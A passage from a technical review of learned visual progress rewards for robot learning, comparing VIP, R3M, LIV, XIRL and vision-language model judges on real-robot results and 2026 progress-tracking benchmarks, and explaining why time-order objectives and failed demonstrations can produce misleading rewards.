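| Success on the real arm (%) | VIP, weighted by reward | VIP, cloning | R3M, weighted by reward | R3M, cloning | No pre-training, cloning |
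|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close drawer | 100 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 30 |
| Push bottle | 90 | 50 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| Place toy melon on plate | 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fold towel | 90 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fairest test of each reward compares its two columns, because they share an encoder and differ only in the weighting. VIP's reward raised the average from 33% to 85%. R3M's reward raised it from 15% to 38%, with all of the gain coming from the drawer and bottle tasks, so R3M's distances carried some useful information about progress. On the melon and towel tasks, R3M's policies failed with or without the weighting, so it is hard to tell whether the reward or the policy's input was at fault.

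Ten attempts per task is a small sample, but VIP's gain is large and appears on all four tasks. Ma and colleagues also saw the VIP-trained robot try again after failing to close the drawer fully or pick up the towel's edge.

Reward-weighted regression is a less demanding test than planning. The robot only decides which recorded actions to copy most closely, and most of those actions came from successful runs. It doesn't search for new situations with high reward, so it has little chance to exploit the encoder's mistakes. R3M's good results on the drawer and bottle are therefore compatible with its poor results in planning.

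When VIP's encoder was trained from scratch on only the robot demonstrations, the arm never completed any task, and its safety system stopped it in almost every attempt. Twenty demonstrations were far too few to train the encoder, though they were enough to train a policy on top of the pretrained one.

Policies cloned with R3M did relatively worse here than in Nair and colleagues' apartment experiments. Ma and colleagues point out that the two sets of experiments used different robots, software and tasks, and that the apartment experiments changed the camera position for each task, while their own used the same position for all tasks. Success rates from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

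### Bumps in the distance

Ma and colleagues also counted how often the distance to the last frame rose from one frame to the next. In their real-robot recordings, it rose in 24% of steps with VIP, 32% with R3M, 37% with the photograph-trained ResNet, 38% with MoCo and 44% with CLIP. With most encoders, the distance rose less often on the robot recordings than on Ego4D, probably because each robot recording shows a single task in a simple scene. R3M was the exception, which suggests that its ability to track the order of frames transfers less well to robots.

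Even VIP's distance rose in almost a quarter of the steps, so a single negative reward is weak evidence that the robot has made a mistake. Adding up the rewards over several steps would be more reliable.

The count is also weak as a test because it measures distance to the last frame of the same video, so the curve has to end at zero whatever that frame shows. A video of a robot dropping the melon on the floor would also end at zero. *SPOC* (2025) uses VIP in the same way, with the last image as the goal, as a baseline for measuring progress in videos of human activities such as chopping a carrot. This works for a video known to end in success, but it can't show whether the person succeeded.

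Ma and colleagues kept the pre-trained encoder frozen throughout to test how well it generalizes. They expected that training it further on task data would improve the results.

### Replacing the goal image with a sentence

*LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) extended VIP to goals described in words, so a user could type "apple in black pot" instead of photographing the finished scene. LIV, short for Language-Image Value learning, has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce embeddings in the same space. The reward is the increase in similarity between the camera image and the sentence.

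LIV adds a second part to VIP's loss. This part matches each video's last frame with that video's description and separates it from the descriptions of other videos, much as CLIP does with photographs and captions. The LIV paper shows that the two parts are closely related, because applying VIP's loss to a written goal gives CLIP's loss, up to a constant, when every "video" is a single frame repeated. Training started from CLIP's weights and used EPIC-KITCHENS, a collection of first-person kitchen videos with 90,000 described segments and 20 million frames.

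On some videos of unfamiliar robots, LIV's distance to the goal fell as the task advanced. When one robot put a hat on a bottle, the distance rose partway through because the robot had lifted the hat higher than necessary. The distance changed less smoothly for written goals than for goal images, and the paper also includes failure cases.

The planning results show how much that roughness hurts performance. Ma and colleagues gave the planner a written goal and compared several rewards in two simulated environments, before and after further training on robot data from each environment. For R3M, the reward came from the network that scores frames against a sentence. LOREL, an earlier method, trains a classifier on the robot data to judge whether the change since the first image completes the instruction.

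| Planning success with a written goal (%) | FrankaKitchen | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0 | 18.2 |
| R3M | 8.8 | 18.3 |
| LIV | 1.3 | 29.7 |
| LOREL | 9.6 | 47.9 |
| CLIP, further trained with LIV's loss | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| R3M, further trained with its own loss | 16.1 | 43.9 |
| LIV, further trained with its own loss | 20.0 | 55.2 |

Without robot data, LIV was the best of the three pre-trained rewards in Meta-World but almost useless in the kitchen, where R3M did better. With robot data, LIV led in both environments, though its lead in the kitchen was within the reported uncertainty. A version of LOREL that started from R3M's weights reached 16.8% in the kitchen.

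LIV's best results depend on robot data as well as human video. Its further training used 12,500 steps of demonstrations in the kitchen and a million steps of random actions in Meta-World. Before this training, the embedding placed the kitchen's images too far from the sentences describing them for the distance to be much use. Replacing the goal image with a sentence saves the user from arranging a finished scene, but it seems to create a need for robot data that VIP could do without when given a goal image.

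### Retesting the losses on equal terms

R3M, VIP and LIV differ in their training data, starting weights or both, so their published results don't show which loss is best. *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (Roy, Barbeau and colleagues, 2025) trained SigLIP2, an image and text network, with each loss on the same 132 successful runs of simulated robot tasks, three per task. It then tested the rewards on three tasks left out of training: pressing a button, opening a drawer and opening a door.

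They added a simple triplet loss for comparison. It takes an instruction and two frames from a run, and requires the later frame to be closer to the instruction than the earlier one by some margin.

One test measured how often the reward correctly identified which of two moments from random and imperfect runs had the higher true reward. Guessing would give 50%. The other measured the rank correlation between the reward and frame order in successful runs. This correlation is 100% if the reward rises at every step. The table gives averages over the three tasks and several camera views.

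| Training loss | Pairs ranked correctly (%) | Rank correlation with time (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original SigLIP2) | 46.9 | −18.5 |
| Time-contrastive, written goal | 65.9 | 60.4 |
| R3M | 66.4 | 61.4 |
| VIP, written goal | 58.1 | 32.4 |
| VIP, written and image goals | 56.1 | 28.5 |
| LIV | 52.1 | 34.0 |
| Simple triplet | 68.9 | 62.6 |

The simple triplet loss performed slightly better than R3M's loss, and VIP's and LIV's losses did much worse. On the door, the reward no longer rose reliably during successful runs with any of the losses, although the triplet, R3M and time-contrastive losses still ranked more than 60% of the pairs correctly. Roy and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent progress in recent methods could come from differences in data and network design.

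Ma and colleagues found the opposite order for R3M and VIP. Differences in data or network can't explain their result, because both encoders used the same footage and type of network. But Ma and colleagues used goal images and tens of thousands of human clips, whereas Roy and colleagues used written goals and a small set of robot runs. VIP's loss may need more data, as VIP's complete failure on the real arm after training on only 20 demonstrations also suggests.

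The retest also changed some of the losses. Its version of R3M leaves out the first frame of the video, which the language part of the original uses to judge change. Its version of LIV includes a term that applies VIP's loss to written goals, which the original dropped from its final loss. Roy and colleagues didn't train a robot with the resulting rewards, so they didn't test resistance to reward hacking, VIP's main advantage. The retest is good evidence that VIP's loss isn't better in general, but it doesn't show that the released VIP encoder is a worse reward than R3M when the user supplies a goal image.

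Most progress rewards now take written goals, according to Zhang and colleagues. They note that goal images capture physical details that words miss but can be sensitive to changes in viewpoint, body, object appearance and layout. Newer methods often use large vision-language models to estimate progress directly. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) still gets its reward from an existing encoder, but uses the one in the robot's own policy, together with the demonstrations that trained the policy. That encoder was already trained on images of the robot's body from the robot's camera, so it has less need for the invariance that researchers hoped R3M and VIP would learn from human video.

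## Checking whether the reward follows task progress

Anyone who has trained or downloaded an encoder can test its reward on recorded video before a robot learns from it. The quickest checks are worth running first, because a reward that fails on recorded video is unlikely to train a robot well.

### Four checks, cheapest first

One way to check the reward is to plot it over time for runs that succeed, fail and overshoot. The goal embedding should come from other videos, since a video's own last frame always gets a perfect score. The reward should end high in successful runs and clearly lower in failed ones. In an overshooting run, such as one where the robot pushes a puck to the target and then off the far side, the reward should peak at the target and then drop. That drop isn't guaranteed, because successful demonstrations stop at the goal, so nothing in training determines where the encoder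 places a puck that has gone too far.

If the curves are hard to judge by eye, successful and failed runs can be compared in pairs. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that score robot tasks, averages each run's score over the last 2% of the run and measures how often a successful run scores higher than a failed run of the same task. Ten successes and ten failures give 100 comparisons, and an uninformative reward scores the successful run higher in about half of them.

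The next test repeats the plots with a body and a camera position that the encoder's training videos did not include, changing one at a time and then both. If the goal will come from a human video when the robot learns, this test also needs a human goal, because VIP's experiments left that comparison out. Comparing runs both within and across camera positions is useful because moving the camera can disrupt comparisons across positions without affecting those within a single position.

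The next check is to score videos that run backwards, pause or contain an interruption, such as a dropped object that the person picks up again. The reward should fall when the video runs backwards, stay level during a pause, and fall when the object is dropped, then recover when the person picks it up.

Playing a video backwards or freezing it, however, cannot test most of the rewards described so far, because they score each image separately. Such a reward gives the same scores in reverse order for a reversed video and repeats one score for a frozen frame, so it passes both tests even if its scores are meaningless. These edits are useful only for models that process several frames together. Testing a single-image reward requires recordings of real pauses and mistakes. During a pause, a shadow may keep moving while the cup stays still. After a drop, the object is back on the table, but the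 arm has not retraced its path.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, warn that videos of successful attempts played in reverse can be physically implausible and may not resemble real errors. For example, a reversed video of pouring beads shows them flying up into the cup, whereas a real spill scatters them over the table.

The final check is to train a robot by RL and measure its success in a way that the reward doesn't use, as Sermanet and colleagues did by weighing the beads. If the reward keeps rising while success stalls, the robot is probably exploiting images that the encoder misplaces, as the planner did with the encoders that VIP was compared against. Recording how the robot fails also helps. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which training against a fixed learned reward could increase both successes and how often the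 robot handled the wrong object.

A poor result in RL doesn't prove that the reward is bad, because the learning algorithm and the control system affect it too. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest using the score first to choose among recorded runs, then to reject known bad behaviour, then for limited policy updates, and only then for full RL. To choose among runs, the score only has to rank them correctly, but RL pushes the robot towards situations in which the score doesn't match progress on the task.

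### Value-order correlation and the clock

Instead of plots, papers often report value-order correlation (VOC), which Ma and colleagues introduced with GVL, a method described below, in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2025). It is the rank correlation between a model's scores and the order of the frames in time, usually averaged over successful videos. If no two scores are equal, it is

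VOC = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n·(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of frames and d is the difference between a frame's rank by score and its rank by time. A score that rises at every frame gets 1, and one that falls at every frame gets −1.

Suppose a six-frame video shows a robot dropping an object partway through a task, picking it up and finishing. One model gives each frame a score equal to the true task progress, while another outputs only the fraction of the video that has elapsed.

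| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True progress (%) | 0 | 30 | 60 | 20 | 70 | 100 |
| Rank of true progress | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Clock's output (%) | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Rank of clock's output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

For the correct scores, the squared rank differences are 0, 1, 1, 4, 0 and 0, which add up to 6. The VOC is 1 − 36/210, or about 0.83. The clock gets a perfect 1.0 even though its scores don't depend on the object. Liang and colleagues use the ordinary (Pearson) correlation instead of ranks, which gives about 0.84 for the correct scores and 1.0 for the clock.

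Using only videos without setbacks stops VOC from penalizing the correct scores, but both they and the clock then get 1.0, so VOC can't distinguish them. A low VOC on smooth, successful videos is a bad sign, but a high one is only weak evidence that the reward follows task progress. The same applies to the rank correlation with time that Roy and colleagues reported for the losses of R3M, VIP and LIV. A clock is less likely to score well on their other measure, which compared the reward with true reward on random and imperfect runs.

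### Why learning from time order produces clocks

The training objectives have the same weakness as VOC. For example, the simple triplet loss that Roy and colleagues tested requires a later frame to be closer to the goal than an earlier one. The six frames above form 15 pairs. Scores based only on elapsed time put all 15 in the required order, but scores that match true progress violate it in two, because frame 4 comes after frames 2 and 3 and shows less progress than either. Training on this video would therefore push the encoder away from the correct scores and towards ones that track elapsed time.

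Without the drop, the clock and true progress order all the pairs equally well, so the loss doesn't favor progress. If the person pauses, the clock again orders the pairs better, because it keeps rising while true progress stays level.

Time-contrastive networks and VIP have the same weakness, because their losses follow time rather than the state of the objects. TCC's loss doesn't explicitly use time order, but the dropped object causes the same problem as a pause. The video passes through 30% progress twice, once before the drop and once during the recovery, and if those two frames look alike, the encoder can lower the loss by encoding them differently.

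An encoder that processes one image at a time has no access to the elapsed time, so it can only estimate it from visual cues that change steadily during the demonstrations. The most obvious cue is the arm, which typically reaches out early and withdraws late. This cue tracks progress well in the demonstrations but poorly in a robot's own attempts, because the robot can make the same arm movements with an empty gripper. RL could teach it to do this.

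### Measures that a clock fails

The clock in the example predicts the direction of four of the five steps correctly, so its direction accuracy is 80%, but it misses the only fall. Falling steps therefore need separate measures of precision (the share of predicted falls that are real) and recall (the share of real falls that the model predicts). The F1 score combines the two as 2·precision·recall/(precision + recall). A model that predicts two falls in the example, one of them real, has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The clock's recall and F1 are both 0. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for rising and falling steps.

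Comparing outputs on successful and failed videos also detects a model that tracks only elapsed time, since its output reaches 100% at the end of every video. For models that use several frames, Liu and colleagues add a test called Cycle-VOC. They play a successful video forwards and then backwards as one sequence. They then correlate the model's output with rising progress in the forward half and falling progress in the backward half, and average the two correlations. The output of a model that tracks only elapsed time keeps rising throughout, so it scores 1 in the forward half and −1 in the backward half, for an average of 0.

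### Estimating progress without task-specific training

Large vision-language models can estimate progress from a written task description, with no training on the task and no goal image. The simplest method is to show the model the whole video in order and ask for a percentage at each frame, but the model might then output increasing numbers regardless of what the frames show.

GVL shuffles the frames to try to prevent this. The model is given the first frame as the 0% starting point and estimates completion for each shuffled frame. The program then puts the estimates back in order. If the model simply raised its estimate with each frame in the shuffled input, the reordered curve would be jumbled. The model could still infer a frame's time from the position of the arm, so shuffling removes only the easiest shortcut.

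TOPReward, which Chen and colleagues published in February 2026, calculates a score from the model's output probabilities instead of asking the model to write a number. It shows the model the video up to the current moment and asks whether the robot has completed the task. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to an answer such as "True". If this probability rises from 1% to 10% and then to 90%, the score rises from −4.6 to −2.3 to −0.1. The two increases in the score are about equal, so the score can reflect early progress even while the probability is still low.

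The original TOPReward rescales the scores within each video so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This is fine for plotting one run, but the rescaled scores can't be compared between runs, because the highest-scoring moment of a failed run also gets 1.

### What the 2026 benchmarks contain

Three benchmarks from late 2026 include setbacks, which VOC on successful videos leaves out. Liang and colleagues built RRM-Bench-1K from 1,117 videos of robots running learned policies on 52 tasks, so the failures arose naturally. Annotators marked when the robot completed, failed or undid part of a task, and fixed rules turned these marks into a progress curve. When the videos are sampled at one frame per second, progress changes in 17,381 steps and falls in 1,702 of them. Liang and colleagues used the benchmark to test 27 models or model settings, including GVL and TOPReward.

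RoboValue instead uses staged mistakes. People remotely controlled two-armed robots through 15 simulated and 20 real tasks, producing 2,792 test runs. In some runs, the operator made an error and then carried on, corrected it, or tried to correct it and failed. For example, after a pen misses its holder, the robot leaves it, retrieves it, or repeats the insertion with an empty gripper. Because these versions begin with the same error, comparing them tests whether a model responds to the outcome or only to the attempt.

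Wang and colleagues' ReSTEP dataset has more footage but only two tasks: handling parcels, and scanning and storing medicine bottles. It contains 3,156 runs totaling 15.7 hours, with labels for each stage of the task and each error. Every run ends in success, so the dataset can test how a model responds to mistakes but not whether it can tell success from failure.

Its progress values also depend partly on time. Within a stage, progress rises at a constant rate, and during an error it falls no faster than it was rising before. Suppose a stage runs from 25% to 50% in 100 frames and an error lasts from frame 40 to frame 60. Progress rises to 35%, falls to 30% during the error, and then climbs twice as fast to reach 50% by frame 100. If the robot had dropped the object in a single frame, progress would fall by only a quarter of a percentage point, even if the object ended up back where it started.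 Wang and colleagues describe these values as a proxy for setbacks and recovery.

The labels in RRM-Bench-1K also depend on judgement. The rules give temporary credit during an attempt and withdraw it if the attempt fails, which accounts for 863 of the 1,702 falls in score. A model that gave no credit for the attempt would keep its score flat, and the benchmark would count that as a missed fall. Another 704 falls follow a dropped object or a failed release, where the loss is more obvious. Only 66 follow the loss of something the robot had already achieved, and they come from seven runs.

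### Which models notice setbacks

The table shows some of the results on RRM-Bench-1K. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both general-purpose models, saw the whole video in order. Flora-Rewarder, VLAC-Cut and RoboReward are models trained to judge robot behaviour. The ranking column shows, on a scale from −1 to 1, how well the final scores order runs of the same task by how much the robot completed.

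| | VOC | Ranking of final results | Precision on falls | Recall on falls | F1 on falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1.000 | 0 | none predicted | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.366 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.697 | 0.237 | 0.354 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.276 | 0.268 | 0.272 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.172 | 0.472 | 0.252 |
| GVL with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.788 | 0.271 | 0.167 | 0.422 | 0.240 |
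| TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.379 | 0.081 | 0.111 | 0.503 | 0.182 |
| RoboReward | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.209 | 0.044 | 0.072 |

No model beats elapsed time on VOC, and none detects falls reliably. GPT-6.1 Sol has the best F1 but misses three-quarters of the falls. TOPReward catches half of them, but only because it predicts falls very often. Its precision is 11.1%, barely better than random guessing, which would get 9.8% because that is the share of steps that are falls. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of fall detection here, because always answering "rising" is right on 90.2% of the steps, more often than any of the models.

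Liang and colleagues compared each model's scores with both true progress and elapsed time on the 131 runs in which progress fell at some point or the robot did not finish, since progress and elapsed time differ in these runs. For 17 of the 27 models, the scores followed elapsed time more closely than true progress in most of these runs.

How the model is prompted also changes the result. When GPT-6.1 Sol was given only two neighbouring frames and asked whether the second was closer to the goal, it caught more falls (35.5%), but a smaller share of its predicted falls were real (32.6%). GVL's shuffling had a similar effect on Gemini 3.8 Flash, raising its recall on falls from 0.196 to 0.422 and lowering its precision from 0.688 to 0.167. Shuffling made the model report more falls but didn't make it better at judging direction overall. Macro-F1 was 0.528 with shuffled frames, 0.564 with ordered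 frames and 0.621 with pairs.

Placing an object in the wrong location is particularly hard to detect. The general-purpose models detected at most 6% of these cases from whole videos and 4% to 35% from pairs of frames. The robot grasps, carries and releases the object normally, so the mistake is visible only in where the object ends up. These models get the destination from a written instruction. A goal image shows the right basket directly, but a small difference between two baskets may hardly affect the distance between embeddings.

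RoboValue tests more of the same abilities on expert runs and staged errors. The recovery column in the next table gives the percentage of error runs in which the score moves in the right direction at every stage. If the directions were random and independent, about 17% would pass. Robo-Dopamine, which compares pairs of states, was the only model given demonstrations, one for each task.

| | Success beats failure (%) | VOC | Cycle-VOC | Errors and recovery (%) |
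|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4 | 0.985 | 0.962 | 32.5 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 90.0 | 0.942 | 0.834 | 26.5 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 (8B) | 86.4 | 0.931 | 0.937 | 38.8 |
| TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-32B | 59.8 | 0.936 | 0.253 | 16.0 |
| RoboReward (8B) | 31.3 | 0.834 | 0.430 | 2.6 |
| LIV | 54.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 24.3 |

TOPReward has an excellent VOC, but its score largely follows elapsed time. If its correlation on the forward half of Cycle-VOC was close to its VOC, its correlation on the backward half must have been about −0.43, so its score tended to rise while the video undid the task. LIV's VOC and Cycle-VOC are equal, as they must be for any reward that scores each image separately, so reversed playback can't test it.

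GPT-6.1 Sol and Flora-Rewarder handle reversed playback well, but GPT-6.1 Sol passes only about a third of the error runs and Flora-Rewarder about a quarter. Even models that detect an error often raise their scores again when the robot tries to correct it, whether or not the correction works. The models are also poor at identifying when an error begins. Flora-Rewarder does best, but its estimates are off by an average of 25.5% of the run's length. A random guess would be off by an average of 25% to 50%, depending on when the error occurred.

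RoboValue also has robots complete the same sub-tasks in different orders. In a tea-set task, Robo-Dopamine 2.0 gave much more credit for placing the cup last than for placing it first. Such a reward could teach a robot to prefer one of several equally good orders.

Wang and colleagues propose REMORA, a model that uses a memory of earlier frames to predict a probability for each level of progress. If two stages look alike, the average of their progress values may describe neither, so REMORA picks the likely value closest to its previous estimate. Its progress estimate can still fall. They found it more accurate and more consistent over time than SARM, an earlier model that estimates progress stage by stage. However, the parcel task is a weak test of how REMORA responds to mistakes, because errors make up only about 15 seconds of more than five hours of stage-labelled footage.

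### Picking out successful runs

Models that miss most setbacks can still choose well among finished runs. In RRM-Bench-1K, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete run in 85% of tasks, compared with 44% for a random choice. RoboReward has the lowest F1 on falls, but 93% of the runs in the top 10% by its final score were fully complete, compared with 47% of randomly chosen runs. RoboReward could therefore select recordings for a robot to imitate, but it would be a poor source of step-by-step reward.

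RoboValue's results seem to contradict this, since RoboReward ranks a successful run above a failed one only 31.3% of the time there. The main reason may be ties, because RoboReward gives only five grades and RoboValue counts equal scores as wrong. Liang and colleagues instead average over ties when selecting a run. Comparisons of success with failure should report ties separately.

TOPReward picked the most complete run in 38% of tasks in RRM-Bench-1K, less often than chance. That test used TOPReward's rescaled scores, which could explain much of the poor result. In RoboValue's test, which used the raw scores, TOPReward with the smaller Qwen model ranked success above failure 67% of the time.

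### Other robots, other cameras and people

RRM-Bench-1K and RoboValue leave out TCN, XIRL, R3M and VIP, and Wang and colleagues name only SARM as a baseline. RoboValue does include LIV, which ranks 13th of the 17 models tested without demonstrations, a list led by Flora and GPT-6.1 Sol. LIV's result comes from comparing images with written instructions, so it is weak evidence about how well the distance to a goal image tracks progress.

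RoboValue tests transfer by replacing the robot with another two-armed model. The leading scores change little. Flora-Rewarder's VOC goes from 0.942 to 0.934 and its success rate in ranking pairs from 90.0% to 91.5%, while GPT-6.1 Sol's Cycle-VOC stays at 0.96. On long tasks in which the robot returns to similar-looking situations, correlation with frame order drops more, from 0.90 to 0.78 for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 0.91 to 0.82 for Flora-Rewarder. Recognizing a finished task on another robot therefore seems easier than tracking which steps are done.

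Changing the scene can lower VOC more than changing the robot. ProcVLM, adapted to each task with one demonstration, had a VOC of 0.91 in the original setting, 0.86 with a different robot, and 0.78 when the scene's appearance, lighting and clutter changed. Adapting a model with a single demonstration may make it depend on the background in that demonstration.

RoboValue doesn't test camera position separately. On RRM-Bench-1K, hiding part of the evidence from the camera lowered Macro-F1 by at least 0.04 for 15 of the 26 single-view models, and by as much as 0.129. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared pairs of moments using three synchronized views, its Macro-F1 rose from 0.635 to 0.727. The benchmark includes five types of robot, but Liang and colleagues report the scores for all five together, so the results don't show how well a model transfers between them.

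None of the three benchmarks tests scores on videos of people. Some of the models were trained on both human and robot video, with mixed results. In RoboValue, RynnValue-4B ranked success above failure 82% of the time, while the smaller version of VLAC did so only 34% of the time when given no demonstration. These figures don't show whether a score stays the same when a hand replaces a gripper, a change that TCN, XIRL, R3M and VIP have to handle.

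Someone building such a reward therefore has to collect some of the evidence. RRM-Hub, an open-source toolbox from Liang and colleagues, can run a new model on the builder's robot videos once the builder writes an adapter for the model. A small set of matched recordings would be enough to test the change from hand to gripper. A person and the robot would each complete the task, fail it, and recover from a drop in front of the same cameras. The builder can then score the person's and the robot's recordings against the same human goal and check whether the reward falls at the drop in both.

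## When the training videos include failures

Failed attempts are useful for testing a learned reward, but training on them as if they were successes can ruin it. XIRL assumes that every training video ends with the task done. This is rarely true of a collection that shows many people or reuses recordings of a robot practising.

### Two places where a failure does damage

Failed videos most obviously distort the goal embedding, which XIRL computes by averaging the embeddings of the last frames of all the videos. Suppose the task is to sweep three blocks into a zone, the embedding is the number of blocks still outside it, and equal numbers of videos end with 0, 1, 2 and 3 blocks outside. The goal embedding is then 1.5. A robot that sweeps in all three blocks and a robot that never moves both end 1.5 from the goal. A robot that stops with one or two blocks outside ends only 0.5 from it, so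 it scores best.

A designer can correct the goal embedding by averaging only frames that show success, but the damage to the encoder is harder to undo. XIRL trains its encoder with temporal cycle-consistency (TCC), which matches a frame to one in another video, matches that frame back to the first video, and penalizes the encoder if the result is not the original frame. For example, the last frame of a successful sweep might be matched to a failed video in which the blocks never move. If the encoder represents only the blocks, every failed frame looks like the start of the task, so the match back lands at the beginning of the successful video and the loss is high. Training can lower the loss by making the embeddings of the two endings similar, using whatever else they share, such as where the agent comes to rest. Failed endings are then close to the goal embedding even when it is averaged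 only from successes.

### What happened to XIRL

In *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) measured the effect of including failures using X-MAGICAL, the simulated sweeping benchmark that Zakka and colleagues built for XIRL. They trained agents on the true reward, the fraction of blocks in the zone, then added increasing randomness to the agents' actions to make them perform worse. This gave 200 training videos and 400 test videos for each of the four bodies, divided evenly by how many blocks the agent delivered. If the groups run from zero to three blocks, only a quarter of the videos show the completed task.

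They trained each reward on videos of the gripper, the long stick and the short stick, then used it to train the medium stick by RL. They measured the true reward over 50 episodes every 5,000 steps and averaged the results over five random seeds. The medium stick is the easiest held-out body to test on.

XIRL trained only on successful videos did best. It even beat RL trained on the true reward, as it had in some of Zakka and colleagues' tests. When XIRL was trained on the mixed videos, its agent did not get a single block close to the zone, even though the researchers had computed the goal embedding from frames that showed success. The fault must therefore lie in the encoder rather than the goal.

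A classifier trained to separate those goal frames from the frames of the mixed videos also made a poor reward. Mattson and colleagues tested only one mixture, so their result doesn't show how many failures XIRL can tolerate.

### Three ways to add judgements of quality

They then tried three methods designed to use human feedback about which videos are better. The researchers generated all the labels from the true reward instead of collecting them from people, so the labels contain none of the mistakes or disagreements that human raters would introduce.

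X-RLHF drops the goal embedding altogether. A network gives each frame a score, and R_A is the sum of the scores over video A. The predicted probability that video A is better than video B is

P(A better than B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)).

If the totals are 3 and 1, the probability is 0.88. Training raises this probability for the video labeled as better. The researchers used 5,000 such preferences, some between videos of different bodies, and generated each one by comparing the videos' average true reward per step. They used averages because the long stick had less time for the task than the others. A preference shows which video is better but not which moment made it better, so the network has to learn that from many comparisons.

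They also tried keeping XIRL's distance-to-goal reward while learning the encoder from the same preferences. This was effectively the same as X-RLHF, because an encoder that can move every other embedding can produce any non-positive reward around a fixed goal. The agents learned no better than with X-RLHF. Recomputing the goal during training worked even less well, because the loss jumped whenever the goal moved.

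XTriplets instead learns the encoder first and computes the distance reward afterwards. Its labels rank three videos from best (A) to worst (C), and training maximizes

e^(−d(A,B)) / (e^(−d(A,B)) + e^(−d(B,C))),

where d is the distance between the embeddings. As printed, this formula has an odd consequence. Suppose A delivers three blocks, B one and C none. An encoder that counts blocks puts B at distance 2 from A and 1 from C, which gives a probability of only 0.27, so training pulls the mediocre video towards the good one. The paper's text calls A the anchor and C the negative, which suggests that the second distance should run from A to C. The probability for the same encoder would then be 0.73. The researchers trained on 4,000 batches of 32 triplets, far more feedback than X-RLHF received.

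XIRL-Buckets changes XIRL least. Someone rates each video by how well the agent did, and TCC aligns only videos with similar ratings. A sweep that delivers one block is then never matched with one that delivers three, so the loss no longer pushes failed endings towards successful ones. The loss also doesn't position the groups relative to one another, so their correct placement depends on one network processing all the images and on images with the same blocks in the zone looking alike. This version also used the correct goal frames.

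About 600 ratings suffice, one per video, versus 5,000 comparisons for X-RLHF. In the experiment, though, the videos were sorted into 18 groups of 32 using the true reward. A person using the five-point scale that the paper suggests would sort them more coarsely and less reliably, and the paper doesn't test how that would affect the results.

### A reward that ranks well and trains badly

Before looking at the trained agents, one might judge these rewards by how well they rank recorded runs. Mattson and colleagues totaled each reward over each of the 400 test videos of the medium stick, then used Kendall's tau to compare the ranking by these totals with the ranking by the true reward.

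| Reward | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order (%) | Agent trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| XIRL, successes only | 0.78 | 84 | Best |
| XIRL, mixed videos | 0.61 | 75 | Failed |
| Goal classifier | 0.61 | 76 | Poor |
| X-RLHF | 0.80 | 85 | Good |
| XTriplets | 0.44 | 67 | Poor |
| XIRL-Buckets | 0.52 | 71 | Good |

XIRL-Buckets trained a far better agent than XIRL on mixed videos did, although it agreed less with the true ranking. X-RLHF had the highest agreement of all but trained a worse agent than XIRL on successes. (The paper is inconsistent about XTriplets. It describes the trained agent as about as poor as the goal classifier's in one place and as far better in another.)

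An unfamiliar body doesn't explain the mismatch, because scores for the medium stick, the body missing from the training videos, were close to those for the three training bodies. XIRL-Buckets, for example, had a tau of 0.52 on the medium stick and between 0.53 and 0.60 on the training bodies.

The reward curves offer a better explanation. The researchers plotted each reward over one failed and one successful run. On the failed run, most of the rewards stayed low and nearly flat. But the reward XIRL learned from mixed videos rose sharply towards the end, although the agent had achieved nothing, probably because TCC had aligned the endings of all the videos with one another. On the successful run, the same reward looked dense and informative, so plotting only successes would not have revealed the problem.

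Adding up the reward over a run can hide an error of this kind. Suppose a reward is −1 at every step until the scene looks finished and 0 after that. A successful run that finishes at step 40 of 50 totals −40. A failed run that drifts at step 45 into a position that the encoder mistakes for the goal totals −45. The successful run scores higher, so the reward is counted as ranking this pair correctly. But an agent learning by trial and error could learn to reach the mistaken position in five steps and stay there. It would then total −5 and have no incentive to touch a block. The recorded runs would seldom show an agent going straight to such a position, because they came from competent agents with noise added.

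Comparing the two runs' final rewards instead of their totals would have exposed the problem, since both are 0. Plotting the failed run would also have exposed it.

The totals also reveal little about whether a reward guides the agent between achievements. The reward XIRL learned from successes kept rising even while the agent moved away from the zone to fetch more blocks. X-RLHF's reward jumped when blocks went in and stayed flat in between, much like the true reward, and it gave little for anything after the second block. Its agent learned to sweep as many blocks as it could in one push and did not go back properly for the rest. XTriplets gave fairly high rewards to states in which the agent was making no progress.

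Many of the test runs delivered no blocks, so their true reward was zero, but the learned rewards gave these runs widely different scores. This variation is useful if it reflects how close the agent came to delivering a block, but harmful if it reflects something irrelevant. Rank agreement with the true reward doesn't show which is the case.

### Playing successes backwards

Videos of real failures take effort to collect and label. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) makes artificial failures from successful videos. Its model receives a written instruction and the frames so far, and predicts progress between 0 and 1. In an ordinary successful video of T frames, the target for frame t is t/T. To make a rewound video, *ReWiND* plays a successful video up to a random frame, then plays some of those frames in reverse.

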